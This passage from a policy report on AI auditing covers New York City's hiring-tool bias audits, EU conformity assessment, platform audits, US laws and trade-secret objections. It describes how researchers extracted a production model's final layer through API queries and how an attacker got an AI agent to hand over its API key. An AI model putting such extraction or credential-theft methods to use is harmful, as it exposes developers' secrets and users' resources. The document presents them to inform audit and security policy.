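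The published audits reported mostly favorable results. After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. They also knew of an employer that, before the study began, had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They don't know why, but the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Interviews with auditors in a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) suggest that the published results were a flattering selection. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The reports of unposted audits are stronger evidence, because the auditors were describing their own clients. The estimate of how many tools fail is more of an impression, and it comes from people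 who sell audits.

Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed. They worried that the rules left enough room for interpretation for a dishonest company to pick favourable data. The same research also covered the public comments on the draft rules. Gerchick and colleagues report its finding that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out characteristics such as age and disability.

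### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues set out to find every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They saved permanent copies because companies often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They then put the results into a common format. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting one audit for each tool, or for each combination of tool and position if the report named positions.

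| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits that lacked race or sex data for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out | 54% |
| Audits with no date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Audits that didn't identify the job | 62% |
| Reports based on real applicants / on test data / unclear | 75% / 16% / 9% |

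The 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, so it can be much higher than the share of individual ratios that were low in Wright and colleagues' sample, which was nine out of 386. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. The most-selected group in each set always has a ratio of 1.0, which leaves 20 that can be lower. If each of those had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier sample, and they were independent of one another, about 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The later audits look somewhat worse than that, although the samples differ too much for a close comparison.

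With 20 chances per audit and some very small groups, a fair tool could easily produce one low ratio, so the 53% isn't a reliable measure of the share of tools that discriminate. All of the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. When Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of ratios separately, 23% of the sets included one below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

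Missing data could change the results in either direction. When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all applicants of unknown race or sex to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit under 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. The second assumption is probably more accurate, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. Some audits lacked this information for well over half of applicants, and it's hard to see what those audits could establish.

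The rules allow test data when there are too few real records, but they set no standards for it, so an auditor can produce excellent ratios without learning anything about the tool. In at least one audit, the auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", where different employers reported identical results without disclosing it. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to come partly from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow pooling data, but an applicant to one of these companies would learn little from its audit about how that company uses the tool.

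One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law makes this sort of audit-washing possible because it sets no threshold for passing, so auditors can write their own standards and announce that their clients have met them.

The researchers also found gaps in yearly reporting. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 to a report for 2024. As before, an employer with no second report may have stopped using the tool, changed how it weights the scores, or ignored the law.

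### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced all of the silent duplicates, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

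The department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and trying to complain about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm note, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Most of the test calls weren't recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

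Even a working phone line might not have helped much. Applicants can complain only if they suspect that a tool assessed them, and an employer that illegally sends no notice removes the most obvious clue. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

The department had also found one problem in its own review of 32 companies that had published audits. It had identified the companies through the work of the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office.

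These companies had at least published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many others should have, which is the larger unknown. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully, so it may never become clear how many were real.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks on whether companies repeat their audits each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

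That refusal matters because sources disagree about how much the department can do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The review of 32 companies shows that the department can at least check public documents without a complaint.

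### Enforcement in 2026

Eight months after the Comptroller's report, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers that this could change quickly. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city has expanded the department's budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division will help with data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their AI tools, including those they use for hiring.

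Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, which will compete with hiring tools for attention. But the department's reply to the Comptroller predates his appointment, and he may be more willing to look for violations than his predecessors. Separately, New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. The study could answer some questions that the published audits can't.

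### Why so few employers publish

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap exaggerates the problem because not all of this software scores people, and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York. But it's still large enough to need an explanation, and researchers and officials have offered several.

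The law's narrow definition of the tools it covers could explain many of the missing audits. An employer that gives a tool's score no more weight than an interview doesn't have to publish an audit, and 23 of the 26 employers who answered the emails in effect said they were in this position. If they're right, the law is working as written but doesn't cover most hiring software.

Outsiders cannot check that claim because employers have discretion. A company could make it after carefully examining how its recruiters use the scores, or after picking the most convenient reading. A recruiter who sees a low score first may never give the interview its official weight, and the company might not know this.

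A more specific explanation is that lawyers advised employers not to publish. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing the employer for discrimination, so a lawyer may consider the city's fines the smaller risk. This fits the auditors' accounts of clients who paid for an audit and kept it private. It explains much less about employers that never commissioned one, and 53% of published audits had at least one low ratio, so many employers published despite the risk.

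Weak enforcement probably keeps these problems going. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum $547,500 for a year of violations, its expected cost is $5,475. That gives it little reason to publish audit results when it is unsure whether the law requires it to.

The definition and the discretion it gives employers probably explain most of the missing audits, because they let an employer publish nothing without knowingly breaking the law. This is a guess, since nobody has examined these companies. The department could test it by asking a random sample of large employers with no published audit to demonstrate their hiring software and show how much weight they give its scores.

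## When other laws require an outside auditor

New York City's law requires employers to hire an outside auditor to calculate impact ratios, but lets them decide whether their tool needs an audit. Other laws divide these responsibilities differently, and some let a company assess itself.

| Rule | Must an outsider assess? | Who picks the outsider? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for covered hiring tools | Employer or vendor | In force |
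| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | No | Nobody | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Yes, unless the company has fully applied official standards | Company, from approved bodies; a public authority for police and border uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Depends on the product law | Usually the manufacturer, from approved bodies | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
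| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes, with two exceptions | Company | Voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | Platform | In force |
| California, SB 53 | No, but the company must describe its use of outsiders | Company | In force |
| New York State, RAISE Act | No, but much the same disclosure | Company | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Yes | Company | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

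### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift.

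The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, the European Commission's text of Article 43 prescribes "internal control", a procedure that involves no outside body. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation.

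A vendor of hiring software therefore faces nearly opposite rules in New York and the EU. New York requires an outsider to do the calculation but accepts any result. The EU sets requirements that the tool can fail, including checks for bias in its data, but lets the vendor assess its own compliance. National authorities can demand the paperwork later, so a false declaration is risky, but nobody outside the company has to check the tool before it goes on sale.

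Providers also make the first judgement about whether a listed system is high-risk. They can claim an exemption if it poses no significant risk, but they must document their reasoning and register the system. This resembles the discretion that New York gives employers, except that registration creates a record and systems that profile people can't be exempted. Most tools that score job applicants probably profile people.

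### When the EU wants an outside body

The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, some providers can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. A provider has this choice only if it has applied the EU's harmonised standards or official substitutes called common specifications. Otherwise, it has to use a notified body.

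According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The Act's technical requirements for the system itself are in a separate set of articles, so this standard isn't enough to let providers assess themselves. If the rules applied today, biometric providers would have to go to an outside body. Many of them could assess themselves once the remaining standards are published.

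Providers can normally pick any notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities and the provider chooses an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does it, so the provider can't pick a lenient assessor.

Notified bodies have fairly deep access in principle. They can examine the training and test data and ask for further tests, or run tests themselves if they aren't satisfied. They can get white-box access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and they have to give reasons for asking. Activations helped little in the fairness experiments, so trying other means first may be sensible for checking bias, but it suits a search for hidden behaviour much less well.

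AI in a regulated product is assessed under that product's own law. Software that helps diagnose disease, for instance, usually needs a notified body already, and that body will check the AI requirements in the same assessment. Where the product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by applying standards, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still allows this, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside auditor.

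### Sixteen months more

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The deadline for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them mainly because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that must approve and supervise assessors.

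A system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its vendor made no significant design changes. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

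The omnibus also tries to ease the shortage of assessors. Some bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them without waiting for a separate approval, although they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. This should make more assessors available, but people who know how to inspect a lift may not be able to judge a machine-learning system. The regulation partly addresses this by letting bodies start before approval only if their competence has already been checked.

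### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The models behind chatbots come under different provisions of the AI Act. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) must evaluate them and do adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't require an outsider to take part. The commitment to involve outsiders comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

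Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, in addition to their own tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, summarises the access evaluators should get, which can include activations, gradients, the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the black-box access that was usual a year earlier, and it includes some of the kinds of access that were useful in auditing games.

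A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

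The first exception makes sense for a minor update, where a full evaluation would take up scarce evaluators' time for little benefit. But it relies on the company's own comparison of the models, and small differences could add up over several releases. The second exception could weaken the incentive to fix the shortage of evaluators it responds to, because a developer that can release without waiting for an evaluator has much less reason to help pay for more of them.

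An early draft of the code gave the government a larger role. The Decoder reported that it called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the EU's AI Office as one possible tester. In the final code, the company finds the evaluators. The AI Office still has the legal power to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it suspects a systemic risk or if the company's information isn't enough. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

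Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission hadn't requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's clearest requirement for outside audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as providing a way to report illegal content and assessing the risks that recommendation algorithms create for elections or children. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024.

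Article 37 of the Act gives auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and bars platforms from obstructing them. To keep auditors independent, it also bars them from auditing a platform if they sold it related services in the previous 12 months, and they must promise not to sell it any for the next 12. Their fee can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

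Yet the platform chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the EU, because the Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But that mainly threatens the platform rather than the auditor, and no second team routinely repeats the auditor's checks.

An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, and readers have to read the conclusion on each duty to tell them apart.

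They also have to look for duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which the auditor must explain. A report with few negative conclusions might mean that the platform is well run, or that the auditor left the hardest questions open. Those questions are likely to concern risk. It's fairly simple to check that a complaints form works, but the law also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and there is no threshold like the four-fifths rule for judging those measures.

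The Act has stronger rules for what happens after an audit. Platforms have a month to say how they will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so, and they must later publish both the audit and their reply. Most auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had no comparable commitment from the companies they examined.

When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the European Union now treats the platform's risk assessment and audit as the "first point of entry" for examining it. This law could therefore require a yearly audit of a chatbot inside a large social network, but would not require one for a more capable model sold only to businesses.

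### American laws without auditors

California and New York State have both passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and both considered compulsory audits first.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected mainly to the way it singled out models by size and cost, not to the audits. The next bill, SB 53, at one stage required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before passing the bill in September 2025.

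The law that remains requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

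SB 53 makes a company's safety promises easier to enforce. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. But without an auditor, the state depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and the company's own disclosures to discover violations.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. As introduced, the bill would have required developers to get outside audits of their safety plans, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and later amendments brought it close to California's law.

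The VET AI Act, which senators introduced in 2024, would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems. This would at least have given auditors guidelines to work from before audits became mandatory.

### The White House accord

The broadest American commitment to external audits isn't a law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

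1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
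4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a reasonable design for an organisational audit. Internal and external auditors examine the same controls, and both can take their findings to directors, who should worry less than a product team about a launch date. It is also more specific than the commitments the White House obtained from seven AI companies in 2023. The companies promised testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

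The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The terms Mascellino describes don't define independence, guarantee the auditor any particular access or require anyone to publish the results.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a schedule. By 31 December, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

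The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired early could help a company notice what its draft standards leave out, but an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to judge it. The accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything, although some signatories already had outside evaluators at work.

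### Should the law require it?

Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue that the law should require outside audits and that the audits should follow clearly defined standards. The main reason is that companies can decline a voluntary audit, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. A mandate also stops competitors from avoiding scrutiny that a careful company pays for. The state laws illustrate the problem with voluntary audits, because they will produce more information about companies that use outside evaluators but little about those that don't.

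Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the EU AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while allowing more time. She criticizes the Act as a whole, but most of the systems she discusses can use self-assessment. If even that is too burdensome, compulsory outside audits would be worse.

Audit costs would burden small companies more than large ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited audit of an AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. For a company just over California's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is 0.06% to 0.12% of annual revenue, which is hard to call prohibitive. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would pay 15% to 30%, although an audit of a single hiring tool should cost much less. Cost is a good reason to exempt small companies or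 share the expense, but not to exempt the largest developers.

The shortage of auditors is a better objection, because a law that suddenly required thousands of audits would probably produce many bad ones. But few firms will train auditors for a market that may never exist. A mandate with a firm date some years ahead, like the one California dropped, would give firms time and a reason to prepare.

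The EU's experience supports the complaint that standards aren't ready. It had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems because its standards organisations missed their deadline. If it had gone ahead, assessors would have been judging systems against requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. But the case for delay is stronger in some areas than in others. An auditor can already calculate an impact ratio or check whether a company followed its own safety policy, even though there is no agreed way to measure deception in a new model.

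Companies can also treat an audit as box-ticking and buy the cheapest one that satisfies the law. More detailed rules on test data would have prohibited the randomly generated scores in New York, but they would also give companies a longer list to work through. A regulator that re-examined a random sample of audits, as happened in Gujarat, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but none of the laws compared here requires this.

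## The trade-secrecy objection and the replies

A company that agrees to an audit, or has to accept one by law, can still refuse to show the auditor its model, data or code. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and privacy among the reasons AI companies resist giving access. The trade-secrecy objection is strong for some kinds of information, especially the weights of a leading model. But it mostly supports controlling how an auditor sees the information rather than refusing the audit.

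### What the law protects

Nobody registers a trade secret, as they would a patent. A company keeps the information to itself, and a court decides whether it qualifies only if a dispute gets that far. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it.
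- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

US federal law has much the same test. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, breaks it into three similar elements in its model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*.

The duty to take reasonable steps to protect secrets explains some of the caution that frustrates auditors. A developer that gave an auditor its training methods without a promise of confidentiality could lose legal protection for them. If the auditor promises confidentiality and breaks that promise, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) treats the disclosure as misappropriation. Companies can therefore share secrets with people who are bound to keep them, as they already do with their lawyers, suppliers and accountants. The duty is a good reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement, but not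 to refuse an audit.

Trade-secret law also permits a lot of investigation. Reverse engineering is lawful in the US. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, EU law also allows people to observe, study or test a publicly available product, although a contract can forbid reverse engineering. A journalist doesn't steal trade secrets just by asking a public chatbot questions.

The European Union directive treats acquiring or disclosing a trade secret as lawful whenever the law requires or permits it, and gives statutory audits as an example. The auditor is still bound by any duty of confidentiality. A platform that must undergo a yearly audit under the Digital Services Act would have trouble using this directive to refuse one.

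### The argument for refusing

The directive's preamble makes a good case for secrecy. Companies invest in know-how because they expect to profit from it before rivals catch up, and small companies rely on secrecy even more than large ones. AI developers are unusually exposed to copying, because a training method that took years of experiments to find can be described in a page. Patents wouldn't help much, since getting one requires publishing the method.

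For this to justify refusing an audit, four things have to be true:

1. The information is valuable because rivals don't have it.
2. An audit would expose it.
3. The harm from exposure would outweigh the benefit of the audit.
4. No less revealing method would do.

### How much of the information is valuable?

METR (2026), in an August post about its own security, sorted the company data it handles into four classes.

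| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that are already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results for public models; keys to use those models |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models; hidden chains of thought; keys to models without their safeguards |
| Highly sensitive | Architecture, training processes, release dates, internal incidents |

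A rival could use most of what is in the bottom two rows, for instance by training its own model on another company's hidden chains of thought. But an auditor can settle many claims without any of that material. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a hiring tool from the number of men and women the tool recommended.

A company might still want to hide those numbers because they look bad, but it's doubtful that this makes them a trade secret in the US. There, the information's value has to come from keeping it from someone who could profit from it. Before Congress amended the definition in 2016, it referred to "the public" instead, which suited a company hiding bad news somewhat better. The EU directive is broader because its preamble counts harm to a company's business or financial interests. But it also says that protection shouldn't extend to cases where disclosure reveals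 misconduct and serves the public interest.

### Can an auditor keep a secret?

A confidentiality agreement preserves a trade secret's legal status, but a competitor who learns the secret will still know it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from a nonprofit that builds privacy software, says it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. Even an auditor who honors the agreement can be hacked, which could expose the secret.

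METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how this could happen. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the app, which an AI had largely written, silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and because the developer had given it the credits for free.

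The second incident came closer to exposing a secret. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put online a tool with a bug that gave access to a database of unpublished evaluation data, which included some sensitive model outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took anything.

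METR was reporting its own failures, though an outside security firm checked the first incident and several AI companies saw the post before publication. As far as anyone knows, no company lost a secret. But METR already had fairly strict controls, which it had described in February, including hardware-based logins and limits on which researchers could read which transcripts. The March attacker got in through a personal server outside those controls.

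Each additional auditor that holds a copy of the same secret adds to the risk. If each of $k$ auditors has a probability $q$ of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each auditor carries a 2% risk, the total risk with five auditors is 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a developer might accept one auditor and object to five. One possible remedy is to keep the material on the company's own systems, so that a break-in at the auditor's office exposes only the auditor's notes and login credentials.

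### What ordinary customers can already copy

The risk from an auditor should be compared with the risk a company already takes by selling access to its model. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people with ordinary API access can work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data, and distil the model by training another one to imitate its answers.

The most striking example involves the last step of a language model. To choose the next word, the model multiplies a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a large matrix $W$ to get a score for every one of the $v$ words in its vocabulary:

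$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary might have 100,000 words, while the model's width, $d$, is only a few thousand. Whatever the prompt, the list of scores is a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $d$ lists can therefore find $d$ by counting how many of them are linearly independent. The lists also reveal $W$ itself, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

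Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two of OpenAI's older models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The interface gave customers only the few highest probabilities, but it also let them raise the scores of chosen words, and the researchers used that to reconstruct the complete lists. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of both models and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048.

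The attack extracted only one layer, not a working copy of the model, and companies can restrict the features that made the attack cheap. Still, a company that sells queries to millions of people can hardly claim that a few thousand black-box queries from an auditor would give away its secrets.

With deeper access, an auditor that received the last hidden layer $h$ as well as the scores $z$ could solve for $W$ exactly with ordinary algebra, given $d$ independent examples. But that hidden layer was also what auditors most needed in the lie-detection experiment. A sensible compromise would be for the company to run the auditor's lie detector on its own servers and return only the verdicts. The auditor would get nearly all the benefit of the hidden layer without receiving the layer's values.

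### Who weighs the harm against the benefit?

If a secret leaks, the company suffers much of the harm, while the benefits of an audit go mainly to job applicants, users and the public. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore refuse some audits that are worth doing. An auditor has the opposite bias, because it wants access and loses much less from a leak. The public also has reason to want a dangerous model's weights kept secret, because someone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards.

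Courts have faced a version of this problem for years, usually because one person wanted to challenge one decision. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he couldn't examine COMPAS, the software that had rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had relied partly on that rating. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer refused to disclose what it called a trade secret, and said the tool had not been designed for sentencing.

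All seven justices ruled against Loomis. They allowed judges to consider the scores alongside other evidence but limited how, "circumscribing its use" in the words of the opinion, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, judges must now receive warnings, including that the company has used secrecy to avoid explaining how it weighs the factors and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

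The warnings are a rather weak remedy. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. ProPublica had audited COMPAS for bias without seeing the algorithm, by comparing thousands of scores with what the defendants did later. Loomis couldn't use that method, because he needed to know whether the software had scored him correctly.

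A federal court in Texas was less accommodating in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district had used secret software from the company SAS to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The court let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. It didn't order SAS to reveal its code, reasoning that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to stop the policy and keep the algorithm secret. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

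This is a good answer to a vendor that says an audit would force it to choose between its secrets and its business. The vendor can keep its secrets, but a public customer may have to buy another product. The answer is weaker when the customer is a private employer, which doesn't owe applicants due process.

Courts can also order disclosure to a limited group. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court required Cybergenetics to give the defence the code of its DNA-analysis software, despite the company's claim of trade secrecy.

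The most useful precedent for audits may be the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that giving one would expose its trade secrets.

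The court held that a company making this claim must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude the right to an explanation in every case involving a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did. Secrecy can still count when the interests are weighed, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

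The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that handing over an algorithm wouldn't be an adequate explanation, because it wouldn't be concise or intelligible. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be more useful, and could reveal less about the algorithm.

The ruling concerns a person's right to an explanation and gives auditors no access. But the procedure would suit audits well, because a company would no longer be the only judge of its own secrecy claim. A&O Shearman points out, however, that the ruling adds to the workload of authorities. An authority that can barely assess a credit score may struggle with an argument about how a frontier model was trained.

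### Checking without taking a copy

The claim that no less revealing method would do is the easiest part of the objection to test, because several such methods exist.

A secure room is the oldest of these methods. OpenMined gives the example of the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers enter without electronic devices, work on a secure computer and submit their analysis code for review. If the code passes, staff run it and send the researchers the results after they leave. An AI company could use the same arrangement for training logs or decision records. It's slow and expensive, though, and an auditor who can't take documents away will find it harder to defend a finding later.

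OpenMined's own software, PySyft, replaces the room with a server:

1. The company loads the real model or records onto a protected server, together with fake versions in the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the fake versions and writes code that works on them.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the company checks what it would reveal.
4. If the company approves, the server runs the code on the real material.
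5. The auditor downloads the answer and nothing else.

For a hiring tool, the code might count recommendations by race and job and return only the totals. Those totals could have shown the problem with individual jobs at pymetrics without releasing any applicant's record.

Step 3 is also the main weakness, because a company can reject an awkward question. A contract could limit the grounds for rejection to specific leaks and send disputes to a third party. The system also suits auditors who already know what they want to ask, because fake data contains nothing odd to notice. Much of the work in auditing games consisted of noticing something odd and following it up.

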